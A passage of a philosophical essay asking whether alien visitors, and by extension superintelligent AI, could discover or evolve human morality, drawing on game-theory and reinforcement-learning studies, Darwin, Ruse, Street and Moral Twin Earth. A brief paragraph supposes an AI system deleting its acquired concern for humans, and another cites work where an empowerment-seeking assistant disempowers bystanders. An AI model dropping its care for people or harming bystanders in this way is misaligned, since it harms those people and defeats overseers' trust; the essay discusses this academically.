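A moderator who looks only two steps ahead punishes all three people, but one who looks ten steps ahead sees that resentment will outweigh the early benefit and doesn't punish the connector. More foresight leads to a better decision, and the moderator doesn't need to know what any human would have decided.

But Kanwal and colleagues supplied the scoring rule, which counts extreme views and disagreement as bad. If they had reversed every sign in it, the moderator would have chosen to punish nobody, because that policy lets polarization do the most damage of those they compared. They say they are not arguing for any particular values, and by moral progress they mean getting better at pursuing a fixed moral objective. The visitors could use this method to pursue a moral objective more wisely, but not to find one.

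Lu thinks it reasonable to expect that a superintelligence would be much more likely than humans to discover objective moral facts, if such facts exist and a mind can discover them. It could avoid many human biases and compare more theories than any person could keep in mind. But humans might be unable to follow its reasoning, and its conclusions might seem as strange to us as our morality would seem to ants. We would then struggle to tell whether it had made a moral discovery or was pursuing an alien goal.

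How much intelligence helps also depends on where moral knowledge comes from. If morality follows from agency, a superintelligence might find a step in the argument that Gewirth and Korsgaard missed. But if moral knowledge comes from feeling pleasure and pain, a superintelligence that felt nothing would have less direct evidence than a child who has felt pain.

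## What agents learn from dealing with one another

Gewirth and Sinhababu both begin with a single thinker reflecting on its own purposes or feelings. But the visitors presumably live together and can help, cheat or punish one another. If agents who care only about themselves learn to cooperate and share because it benefits them, the visitors might arrive at much of morality without knowing that humans exist.

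### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these scores:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you score more by defecting. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

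Repeating the game changes this, because players can respond to earlier moves. The strategy tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Suppose the game has a 0.346% chance of ending after each round, so that it lasts 289 rounds on average. Against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates can expect about 867 points. A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or about 293 points. Even a completely selfish player should therefore cooperate with tit for tat.

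Around 1980, Axelrod invited people to submit programs for playing the repeated game and had every program play every other. Tit for tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted, won the first tournament against 13 other entries and a second with 63. Axelrod thought it did well because it never defected first, retaliated and forgave promptly, did not try to outscore its opponent, and was easy to understand. This sounds like moral advice, although the programs were competing only for points.

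Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving code running again and repeated Axelrod's second tournament 25,000 times (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, 2025). Tit for tat won 63% of the repeats. A program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so with different luck Axelrod might have announced a different winner. Tit for tat also benefited from the mix of entries, because its earlier victory was well known and many entrants had designed programs to resemble it or cooperate with it.

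Mistakes are a serious problem for tit for tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another accident interrupts the pattern. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of being reversed, tit for tat lost its lead. Borufsen's program, which can break this cycle, came tenth, ahead of tit for tat.

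They also held a tournament with 272 programs, in which none of Axelrod's original entries finished higher than 16th. Most of the top programs had been trained by computers. These programs cooperated with each other but seem to have exploited weaker opponents. So the best-scoring strategy depends on who else is playing, and it may include exploiting weak opponents if there are enough of them.

In his prisoner's dilemma tournaments, Axelrod chose the scores, including the 3 points that make mutual cooperation worthwhile, and had each pair of programs play repeatedly. The people who wrote the programs already knew how humans reward and punish each other. The tournaments show that reciprocity can score well, but not that agents would discover it for themselves.

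### What selfish learners discover

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that begin without a strategy and learn from their own rewards. In its version of the game, a player who helps loses *c* points and the other player gains *b* points, where *b* is larger than *c*. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agents give to future rewards. If γ is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now.

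The agents often learned a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after any round in which both players made the same move and defects otherwise. Suppose two such players are cooperating and one considers defecting once. The defector saves *c* now. In the next round both players defect, so the defector misses the *b* − *c* that cooperation would have brought, and after that they cooperate again. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if γ(*b* − *c*) > *c*, or

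γ > *c* / (*b* − *c*).

If help costs 1 and is worth 3, the agents will keep cooperating as long as γ is above one half.

Tit for tat is not stable among these learners. When a partner defects by accident, a patient learner does better to ignore the defection than to start a cycle of retaliation, so the learner drifts towards always cooperating. An impatient learner does better to always defect.

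Permanent defection is stable too, because an agent whose partner never helps gains nothing by helping. In the simulations, chance variation in the agents' experiences could move them out of this state, but self-interest can sustain both cooperation and defection. Visitors who had learned only from their own rewards might have ended up in either state.

Cooperation can survive even when agents know nothing about their partners' past behaviour. Geng and colleagues describe a world in which any defection spoils the environment, so that help is worth less until everyone cooperates again. Patient agents then learn to cooperate unconditionally. Group size matters in a version where groups contribute to a common pot. If contributions triple in good times and grow by half in bad times, and γ is 0.9, their formula allows stable cooperation in groups of four but not five.

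### Judging people by reputation

People also help strangers they will never meet again. Indirect reciprocity explains this by reputation: I help you, others hear about it, and they help me. For this to work, a community needs a social norm, meaning a rule for which actions earn a good reputation.

"Stern judging" is one such norm. Under this norm, it is good to help good people and to refuse to help bad ones, and bad to do the opposite. Smit and Santos (2024) compare it with three others in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*. The table shows the reputation someone gets for each action.

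| Action | Stern judging | Simple standing | Image scoring | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good person | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses to help a good person | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad person | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses to help a bad person | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |

Under image scoring, people who punish a cheat by refusing to help look like cheats themselves. Under shunning, bad reputations spread, because anyone who meets a person with a bad reputation gets one too, whether they help or not. Stern judging and simple standing avoid both problems and can keep a population cooperating. But they differ on whether it is wrong to help a bad person, so the need to cooperate does not settle that moral question.

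The word "good" also means little here beyond "someone the others will help", and nothing else about the rule makes it a term of praise. If we swap "good" and "bad" throughout the stern judging column and the list of actions, we get the same rule, so a community that helped only people labelled "bad" would work just as well.

### Learning to be fair between groups

Smit and Santos studied whether agents would treat another group fairly. They divided a population into a majority of 90% and a minority of 10%, and let agents base their choices on whether the other agent belonged to their own group. Each norm had one rule for judging dealings within a group and one for judging dealings between groups, which made 256 possible norms. The researchers measured fairness by dividing the average payoff of the worse-off group by that of the better-off group.

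The first step was to work out which combinations of norms and strategies were stable when help was worth five times its cost. If the majority always defected, the minority could not keep up cooperation even among themselves, but a defecting minority did not stop the majority from cooperating among themselves. Some norms supported a society in which the majority helped only its own members and the minority helped nobody. The norms that did best on both cooperation and fairness used either stern judging or simple standing for each kind of dealing, though not necessarily the same one for both.

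The researchers then let 50 agents learn from their own payoffs over 250,000 interactions, and repeated this 50 times. Fewer norms worked, even though help now gave the recipient ten times what the helper gave up. Stern judging and close variants still produced close to the predicted levels of cooperation and fairness, but under some other norms the agents failed to reach the fair outcome.

When the benefit of help was smaller relative to what the helper gave up, the agents succeeded only if some of them began with a preference for ignoring group membership and helping anyone with a good reputation. They could unlearn this preference later. A good reputation is useless if nobody rewards it, so in a population where everyone refuses to help, the first agent to help gives something up and gets nothing back. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), Anastassacos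 and colleagues met a similar problem in 2021, when cooperation did not arise in their experiments until they added agents with fixed strategies or gave the learners an extra reward.

Such help isn't always necessary. Geng and colleagues tested eight well-known pairs of norms and strategies. In their simulations, agents that began by always defecting could learn the cooperative strategy in each pair. But the researchers still supplied the norm, and they assumed in their analysis that agents almost always knew each other's reputations.

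Lin and colleagues put a single selfish learner into a population that already followed one of two norms for assigning reputations, stern judging or simple standing. Without being told which reputations were good, it learned whom to help and what to report about others, and it earned 99% of what full cooperation would have given it. Several standard learning methods ended up treating everyone alike. Visitors who settled among us might pick up our norms in a similar way, but they would still be learning from human moral judgements, because our reputations consist of those judgements.

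A stronger test would let the agents invent the norm. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learned for themselves how to rate their neighbours and cooperated more than agents with any of the four norms in the table. But Lin and colleagues point out that this method adjusts each agent's reward according to its reputation. The designers therefore made a good reputation worth having, which is part of what the agents would otherwise have had to discover.

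### Dividing money

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other (the responder) accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A selfish responder should accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer should offer as little as possible. Human proposers usually offer 40% to 50%, and responders often refuse offers below 20%.

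Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, gave learning agents an extra reward whenever both players received the same amount. With a large enough reward, proposers always offered half. The researchers had written fairness into the agents' goals, so this does not show it arising unaided. The reward was also a rather crude measure of fairness, because when agents had no other reward, responders did just as well by demanding too much and leaving both players with nothing, which also counted as equal.

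In the comparison case in *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), agents were rewarded only for their own payoffs and not for fairness, yet about 85% of offers and demands were for half. Responders sometimes kept demanding half, and some proposers offered it rather than keep losing the deal. This happened mainly when agents learned slowly from experience and gave future rewards a lot of weight.

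But the proposers in this experiment could offer only 30%, 50% or 80%. A proposer who wanted to offer slightly more than 30% had to offer 50%. The result also depended on the lowest offer available. When it was 10%, nearly everyone settled on an equal split, but when it was 45%, only about half of them did. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes another experiment, in which agents moved their offers and demands up or down instead of choosing from a fixed list. Fairness increased there too, but again only under some settings.

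Zhang and colleagues found that what the agents remember matters just as much. In one version, proposers based each offer only on their own previous offer, not on what the responder had demanded. With no reward for fairness, equal splits disappeared and everyone settled on the lowest offer. So selfish agents can learn to divide things equally, but this seems to result from hard bargaining under particular conditions rather than from a general tendency towards fairness.

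Other researchers build fairness into their agents instead of leaving it to bargaining. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, warn that selfish agents may develop norms that exploit some for the benefit of others. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they give their berry-gathering agents a bonus for improving the position of whoever is worst off. These agents formed fairer societies than ordinary learners did, but the moral principle came from Rawls, not from anything the agents learned while gathering berries.

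### Helping by widening choices

The agents described so far help others because they get something in return. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) tried to build agents that help without any return and without knowing what the other agent wants. The helper tries to give the other agent, called the leader, more options. Most goals are easier to reach from a position with many options, so the helper can often be useful without knowing the leader's goal.

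They measured choice in three ways:

- *Discrete choice* is the number of situations the leader could reach within *n* steps.
- *Entropic choice* also takes account of how likely each situation is. If the leader reaches situation *s* with probability *p*(*s*), it equals −Σ *p*(*s*) log *p*(*s*).
- *Immediate choice* applies the same formula to the leader's next action alone.

For example, a leader who is equally likely to go in any of four directions has an immediate choice of 2 bits. If the leader goes one way 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time, the immediate choice is about 0.24 bits.

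The researchers tested the helpers in three environments. The simplest was a grid where the leader wanted an apple. In one layout, a door blocked the way and stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand on the switch. In another layout, the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor. Some short-sighted helpers blocked the entrance because the leader would have few options in a dead end, and this kept it from reaching the apple.

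In a foraging game, the leader could collect apples only if the helper stood on the other side of them. Helpers that maximized the leader's immediate choice did about as well as helpers that received the leader's own rewards. In a game of tag, where three helpers protected a leader from pursuers, the leader was caught less often when the helpers maximized its immediate choice than when they received its rewards. The researchers suggest this was because choice changes from moment to moment and so gives constant feedback, while a penalty for being caught comes only occasionally.

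This method is promising for the visitors because it doesn't require them to know what humans value. But Franzmeyer and colleagues decided for the helpers that more choice is better, how far ahead to look, and whose choices count. In the game of tag, the helpers protected the leader by getting in the pursuers' way, and the pursuers' loss of options wasn't counted. The measure also handles commitments badly, since a helper that always tried to keep someone's options open might discourage them from marrying or having children.

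*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the idea to larger problems, with a method in which an assistant tries to increase the effect that a person's actions have on the world. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant that does this for one person can leave a bystander with less power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) addresses the problem of serving many people by combining everyone's power into one total. This required choosing which conditions a fair total should satisfy, so although the assistant may not need to know anyone's goals, somebody still has to decide how to weigh one person's power against another's.

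### Eigenmorality

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Eigenmorality* proposes working out who is moral from the record of who cooperates with whom. It starts from the idea that moral people cooperate with other moral people and refuse to cooperate with immoral ones. This looks circular, but Google's founders handled a similar circularity when they ranked web pages by how many important pages linked to them.

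The method begins by giving everyone the same score. Each person's new score is then the total of the scores of everyone they cooperate with, and the calculation repeats until the proportions stop changing. In the final state,

λ*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *C*<sub>*ij*</sub>*s*<sub>*j*</sub>,

where *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is person *i*'s score, *C*<sub>*ij*</sub> is how much *i* cooperates with *j*, and λ is the factor by which all the scores grow in each round. Mathematicians call such a set of scores an eigenvector, hence the name.

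In one version, *C*<sub>*ij*</sub> runs from 0 to 1, so cooperating with a bad person never lowers anyone's score. In the other it runs from −1 to 1, and people raise their scores by being unkind to those with negative scores. Aaronson's student Tyler Singer-Clark tried both on a tournament like Axelrod's. Always cooperating necessarily came first in the version without negative numbers. In the other version, a forgiving variant of tit for tat that retaliates only after two defections won, and always cooperating finished in the bottom half. Always defecting came last in both. These results fit most people's intuitions fairly well.

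They fit much less well when a society is divided. Suppose three people cooperate only with each other, and two others do the same. In the version without negative numbers, each member of the larger bloc cooperates with two people and each member of the smaller bloc with one. The scores go as follows:

| Round | Each of the three | Each of the two | The pair's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
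| Start | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 14% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.07% |

In the end, the larger bloc has the entire score, although both blocs behave in the same way. As long as the pair outside it never cooperated with its members, the pair's share would shrink to nothing, whether the larger bloc ignored them, robbed them or always helped them. If the pair instead always cooperated with all three members of the larger bloc and got nothing in return, they would recover, and each of them would end up with three times the score of each member of that bloc.

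Allowing negative numbers makes the problem worse. If each bloc is as kind as possible to its own members and as cruel as possible to the other, the three end up with equal positive scores and the two with negative scores of the same size. Aaronson gives a similar example, in which 98% of people are kind to each other and cruel to the other 2%, who are cruel in return. Both versions rate the majority almost perfectly good and the minority almost perfectly evil.

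Aaronson accepts that eigenmorality cannot be the foundation of morality, because choosing between versions of it is itself a moral judgement. Someone has to decide what counts as cooperation, whether punishing bad people is praiseworthy, and whether it matters who started a fight, a factor left out of Singer-Clark's program. He adds that search rankings are useful even though engineers needed some idea of importance to design them. This is a good defence of eigenmorality as a tool for people who already have moral views, but visitors without any would have no reason to be troubled by how it rates the 2%.

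### People with nothing to offer

A larger bloc can ignore a smaller one without losing much. This is the main objection to mutual-advantage theories of morality, which hold that moral rules are the ones that benefit everyone who follows them. In this context, philosophers call people vulnerable if they cannot add to what others gain by cooperating. David Hume imagined creatures so much weaker than us that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thought we would owe them kindness but not justice.

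The same problem appears in the mathematics. Under the most unforgiving strategy that Geng and colleagues consider, which never cooperates again after a partner defects, cooperation benefits a selfish agent only if γ > *c* / *b*, where *c* is what the agent gives up by helping and *b* is what the partner gives back. If the most the partner can give back is less than *c*, γ would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. So selfish agents, however patient, will not help such a partner for the sake of what that partner can do for them.

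Agents might look after the sick for the sake of their reputations. If a community thinks badly of anyone who neglects the sick, its members have a selfish reason to help. *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (Vanderschraaf, 2011) defends the theory that justice is mutual advantage against the objection that it excludes the vulnerable, and *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection* (Sugden, 2021) discusses a later model of Vanderschraaf's in which people aid the vulnerable. But a community could just as easily think badly of anyone who wastes food on the sick, and that norm would also sustain itself as long as people shunned those who broke it.

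*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates the charge that such a theory *cannot* protect the vulnerable from the charge that it does not *guarantee* to protect them. A single model in which people help the vulnerable is enough to refute the first charge, but not the second, which is more serious for anyone who thinks neglecting the sick would be wrong whatever the local norm was.

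Contractualists try to keep the idea of agreement without relying on bargaining power. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they think we should treat people according to principles that nobody could *reasonably* reject. Even a sick person with nothing to trade could reasonably reject a principle that let everyone else leave them to die. Animal Ethics, an animal advocacy organization, argues that a contract can also protect those who didn't draw it up, so rational beings could agree on rules that protect babies and animals.

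These replies protect the vulnerable much better, but only by adding something that selfish agents do not learn from their payoffs. An agent would have to care whether others could reasonably object to its behaviour, and have some idea of which objections are reasonable. Nussbaum (2004), in *Beyond the social contract*, doubts that contracts are the right starting point. She argues for starting instead from the idea that people are needy and social animals whose dignity does not depend on what they produce, and that living together is valuable for its own sake.

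### If cooperation required cruelty

Some critics ask people who equate morality with cooperation whether torturing babies would be right if it were the best way for humans to cooperate with most other beings in the universe. Torture might serve that purpose by proving that we were willing to set our own preferences aside.

Few people would say yes. A defender of the theory is more likely to reply that cooperation would never require this. Critics then ask how the defender knows. If the answer is "because torturing babies is obviously wrong", the defender is using a moral belief to decide what cooperation requires, and must have got that belief from somewhere else.

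The defender could answer that our horror of cruelty evolved because cruel people made bad partners, which would make it evidence of what cooperation requires. This may be partly true, but the evidence is weak, because natural selection has also favoured animals that kill their rivals' young.

The argument does not refute the theory. It relies on our confidence that torturing babies is wrong, and someone could insist that this confidence would be misplaced in such a strange universe. Similar questions cause trouble for other theories, such as the view that only pleasure is good. But a milder version of the argument doesn't depend on a strange universe. Under stern judging, a person who feeds an outcast deserves a bad reputation, and communities that follow this norm can cooperate very well. Anyone who thinks feeding the outcast is right even in such a community must have a reason other than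 the norm's success.

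## Whether minds with a different origin would reach the same morality

A norm that holds one community together might ruin another whose members feed, breed and raise their young differently. Even if beings with a separate evolutionary history developed a morality by living together, its rules could be very different from ours.

### Darwin's hive-bees

Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it became about as intelligent as human beings. Social animals enjoy each other's company and feel some sympathy for each other. These feelings last, whereas a desire such as hunger is strong for a short time and hard to recall afterwards. If an animal with a good memory snatches food from a companion, the memory will trouble it later, when it is no longer hungry but still wants company. Darwin thought conscience began with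 this sort of discomfort. Once the animals could talk, they could tell each other how they expected everyone to behave, and habit would strengthen their obedience.

This process does not determine what the conscience will demand. Darwin wrote that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a "sacred duty" to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. They would still feel torn between impulses and think afterwards that they ought to have followed one rather than the other.

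Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin doubted this because he believed many human societies had dealt with the same problem partly by killing baby girls. The writer Frances Power Cobbe objected that the bees' duties would be the reverse of ours. Darwin answered that bees had acquired their instincts for the good of the community.

His answer to Cobbe suggests that bees and humans might share a principle, such as "do what your community needs", and differ only because their communities need different things. If so, the visitors might already have the principle and need only facts about how humans live to work out our duties. But most people put limits on this principle. They would think it wrong to kill a healthy brother even if the community would be better off without him, so they disagree with the bees about more than facts.

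Holmes Rolston III suggests in *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* that the Golden Rule may be as universally true as the theory of relativity. But a bee that would want to die once she became a burden to the hive could follow the rule by killing her brothers when they became burdens. Extraterrestrial visitors might share the rule and still not know how humans wish to be treated.

### Prohibitions on other planets

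In his 1985 essay *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?*, the philosopher Michael Ruse doubted that even a prohibition as firm as the human one on rape would hold on every planet. Asla (2017) uses the example to ask how far such a conviction depends on accidents, such as our having two sexes. A species without sexes would have no use for this prohibition. That would not make the prohibition arbitrary, since members of the species might still think it wrong to use someone's body without consent. Asla also cites Ruse's suggestion that humans and aliens might share the principle of seeking the greatest happiness.

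Ruse (1984) argued in *Evolution and Morality* that if our ancestors had been cave-dwellers instead of savannah primates, we might feel obliged to eat our children. He thinks natural selection gave us the belief that helping is objectively right because people cooperate better with this belief than if they have to calculate the benefit each time. He calls the belief a collective illusion.

Ruse also argued that objective moral facts would make no difference to anything. If two universes were identical except that only one contained an objective morality, the same people would evolve in both, and they would all believe that they should love their neighbours. The moral facts would therefore be redundant, and Ruse thinks a redundant morality could not be what anyone means by an objective one.

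Many moral realists would deny that two such universes are possible. If moral facts supervene on non-moral facts, then universes with the same people, pains and kindnesses must also have the same moral facts. On Boyd's view, friendship and cooperation are part of what goodness is, so a universe that has them cannot lack goodness. Ruse's argument works only against a morality that could be absent while everything else stayed the same.

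Ruse may also exaggerate how easily morality could have been different. He traces much of it to helping relatives and returning favours, and says there is strong evidence for both throughout the animal world. If these behaviours evolve so widely, the visitors could well have norms of reciprocity, whatever they thought about eating children. Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, agrees with Ruse that our morality comes from an evolved capacity, but argues that a radically different morality could not have evolved.

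### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses evolution to argue against the kind of realism on which some things are good or right whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value.
2. Either this influence has some relation to attitude-independent moral truths, or it has none.
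3. If it has none, most of our moral beliefs could be true only by a remarkable coincidence.
4. If it has one, the reason must be that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce.
5. But science has a better explanation of why our ancestors valued what they did.
6. So realists must accept either that most of our moral beliefs are probably false or a poor scientific theory.

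In support of the first premise, Street points out that people everywhere see a reason to do what would save their lives, help their children or repay a favour. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach would soon die out. Chimpanzees also seem to feel inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street thinks that natural selection acted on such feelings long before anyone could put a moral judgement into words, and that the feelings later influenced those judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they should kill another man's children, and the children's mothers might not hold it against them.

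The philosopher Erik Wielenberg doubts that a species with the family life of lions could have a morality. As IEET's *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?* explains, he thinks our moral capacities depend on a long childhood, with parents who form lasting bonds and other adults who help to raise the young. Kracher (2006) argues in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia* that imaginary aliens are relevant to our own conduct only if they could exist in our universe, or very nearly. If so, it matters whether a moral species with a lion's family life is possible. But humans are Wielenberg's only example of a species with a full morality, so he has little evidence about what other species would need. He admits that intelligent social insects would be so unlike us that it is hard to say whether they are possible.

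Street illustrates the third premise with a boat that sets out for Bermuda but drifts with the wind and tides, so that it would arrive only by luck. One objection is that people can steer by reasoning about their values and rejecting some of them. Street answers that people can only test some values against others. If selection distorted their values as a whole, it also distorted the ones they use to correct the rest.

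The fourth premise describes a view that Derek Parfit considered, that selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, just as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street thinks that valuing works more like a reflex. A reflex makes a person pull their hand back from a hot surface, and the belief that one should return favours makes a person help those who have helped them. Returning favours is advantageous whether or not the belief is true. This explains why people have these values and not others without assuming independent moral truths. Someone who says the beliefs spread because they were true still has to explain how their truth helped anyone to have children.

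Artiga (2015) defends the view that our moral attitudes track moral facts, arguing in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to it fail. The view is easiest to believe on Boyd's account of goodness, since an animal can gain by noticing what its companions need. But Street can still ask how anyone could know that Boyd's account is right without relying on values that selection helped to produce.

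### When survival really is good

Many realists reject the fourth premise. David Enoch, for example, suggests that survival is usually good. If so, natural selection, which favours beliefs that help creatures survive, will tend to favour true moral beliefs, even though nobody came to hold them *because* they were true. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation, because the goodness of survival is a third factor that connects the beliefs with the truths. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that T. M. Scanlon's form of realism does not need tracking either, but that it then faces a different version of the dilemma.

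Street replies that explanations of this kind assume what is in question. Selection would have given us the belief that survival is good whether or not it was true. Darwin's intelligent bees could argue in the same way that serving the hive is good, that selection made them value what serves the hive, and that their values are therefore mostly correct, including their duty to kill their brothers. Bees and humans would each conclude that their own values were reliable, but they could not both be right about killing brothers in the same circumstances.

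Enoch's defenders can answer that nobody can check any source of beliefs without relying on some beliefs. For instance, we test our eyes by looking at things. This is a good reply to someone who demands a proof that assumes nothing. But we can explain why our eyesight is reliable by pointing out that animals that misjudge the distance to a cliff tend to die, and a species with bad eyesight could not use that explanation to show that its eyesight was good. A species with values opposite to ours could use the third-factor explanation to defend them as well as we can use it to defend ours.

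If Enoch is right, the visitors' evolved values give them a fairly reliable place to start. They would know that survival is good, and might correct their other values by reflection. If moral truths exist but have nothing to do with selection, the visitors' evolved values, like ours, would match those truths only by chance. Agreement between us would not show that either side had reached the truth, because similar selection pressures could have led both to the same mistakes. If Street is right that moral truth depends on attitudes, the visitors' values are a guide only to their own reasons.

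### Sharks, dolphins and mathematicians

In *Against Coercion*, a paper on how humans and AI systems might come to share values, Sekatskaya (2026) distinguishes two ways in which very different minds could agree about morality without being forced to. The first is discovery, since humans, machines and extraterrestrials could all find moral truths if these are like mathematical ones. The second is convergent evolution, in which social species might develop similar norms because they all have to cooperate, just as sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to move quickly through water. Sekatskaya's example is a rule against killing members of one's own group, since groups without this rule tend to die out.

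Darwin's example of bees shows that the rule would need exceptions, since worker bees kill their brothers and their hives still thrive. A norm that evolves because it helps a group need only protect the members the group needs. Convergent evolution would therefore give the visitors our norms only to the extent that they had faced our problems, just as dolphins evolved streamlined bodies for swimming but bats, which are also mammals, did not.

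This suggests a way to tell the two kinds of agreement apart. If species agree because they evolved under similar pressures, those with similar ways of life should agree most, whereas way of life should matter less if they agree because they have discovered the same truths. If an intelligent species descended from something like bees condemned cruelty to strangers, that would therefore be better evidence of moral truth than if an intelligent ape did. This comparison cannot yet be made, because there is no second intelligent species available to study.

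Agreement based on mutual benefit may also end when the benefit does, whereas a proof remains correct even when it is inconvenient. Sekatskaya considers an AI system that has acquired a concern for humans and later becomes able to delete that concern. She compares this to offering people a pill that would make them stop caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse it, even for a reward. A concern that arose through evolution can outlast its usefulness because the creature does not want to lose it. But the comparison works only for minds that really care, and visitors who kept their agreements purely for profit would have no reason to refuse the pill.

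### Would their code be a morality?

Suppose the visitors use a word to praise some actions and condemn others, and human translators render it as "right". The translation may be wrong. According to Lu, an AI system would have its own ethics if it could reason about morality, intend what is right and revise its principles. Darwin's intelligent bee could pass the same test. The test separates creatures with their own principles from those that merely follow orders, but it does not show which principles are *moral*, because it already relies on the idea of morality.

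Asla retells a story by Joel Kupperman in which aliens called Throgs conquer the Earth and discover that they enjoy watching humans being skinned alive. A group of philosophers tries to persuade them that this is wrong. The Throgs listen carefully, but they recognize only duties that come from agreements between equals or from the general conditions of Throg life, and neither kind protects humans. The Throgs seem to have a morality, and most readers will also think they are making a terrible moral mistake. They can be making one only if their word "wrong" is about the same thing as ours.

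Boyd's theory of reference makes this doubtful. He thinks, roughly, that a word refers to whatever property regulates its use, meaning the property that causes people, over time, to use the word to say mostly true things about that property. On this theory "water" refers to H<sub>2</sub>O, even for people who know no chemistry. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where a different liquid, XYZ, fills the lakes and comes out of the taps. When people there say "water", they mean XYZ. If someone there says "water isn't H<sub>2</sub>O" and someone from Earth says "water is H<sub>2</sub>O", both are right and they do not disagree.

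In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a moral version of this story against Boyd. Suppose that on Earth, the property that regulates the word "right" depends on the consequences of actions. On Moral Twin Earth, people feel guilt more easily and sympathy less easily, and the property that regulates their word depends on duties that hold whatever the consequences. Both peoples use the word to decide what to do and whom to blame. Someone from Earth says it is right to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others, and someone from Moral Twin Earth says it is not. On Boyd's theory, both could be right because they are talking about different properties, as in the case of water. But they seem to disagree, so Horgan and Timmons conclude that Boyd's theory is wrong about moral words.

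However, people can clash without disagreeing about any fact. If one person wants to build on a field and another wants to farm it, they may agree on every fact about the field and still be unable to carry out both plans. The two peoples might clash over the trolley in the same way, because each uses "right" to settle what to do. A defender of Boyd could therefore accept that the two peoples are in conflict but deny that this shows they are talking about the same property.

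If Boyd is right, visitors who studied their own needs would learn about the property that regulates their use of their moral word, which may differ from the one that regulates ours. Darwin's bee might be telling the truth in her own language when she calls it right to kill her brother. If Horgan and Timmons are right, she disagrees with us, but their argument doesn't show which of us is mistaken.

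### Properties that are easy to refer to

Moral realists have another reply to Horgan and Timmons, based on an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. The way people use a word never completely determines what it means. Everything people have called "green" is also "green until the year 2100 and blue afterwards", so their past use of the word fits both meanings. Lewis thought "green" means green because some properties are more natural than others, and words tend to refer to the more natural ones. Philosophers call such properties reference magnets.

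For Lewis, the most natural properties are basic physical ones, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the more briefly they can be defined in terms of these. Ranking properties this way is close to measuring their Kolmogorov complexity in a language whose basic words stand for the most natural properties. Nobody could make values simple by adding a basic word for them, because the language has to match the basic structure of the world.

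Mark van Roojen in 2006, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, applied the idea to Moral Twin Earth. If one highly natural property is close to the way both peoples use "right", the word may refer to that property in both languages. The two peoples would then be talking about the same thing, and at least one side would be wrong about the trolley.

Lewis gave no formula for weighing naturalness against fit with people's use of a word, but a simple invented one illustrates the tradeoff. Each possible meaning's score is the number of bits needed to define it plus the number needed to list the verdicts it gets wrong, and the word refers to the meaning with the lowest score. Suppose people have given verdicts on 1,000 cases, and the exact pattern in those verdicts takes 2,000 bits to define. A nearby rule fits 900 of the verdicts. There are about 2<sup>464</sup> ways to choose 100 cases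 out of 1,000, so identifying the rule's errors takes about 464 bits.

| What "right" might refer to | Definition | List of exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact pattern in people's verdicts | 2,000 bits | None | 2,000 bits |
| A nearby rule that takes 300 bits | 300 bits | 464 bits | 764 bits |
| A nearby rule that takes 1,800 bits | 1,800 bits | 464 bits | 2,264 bits |

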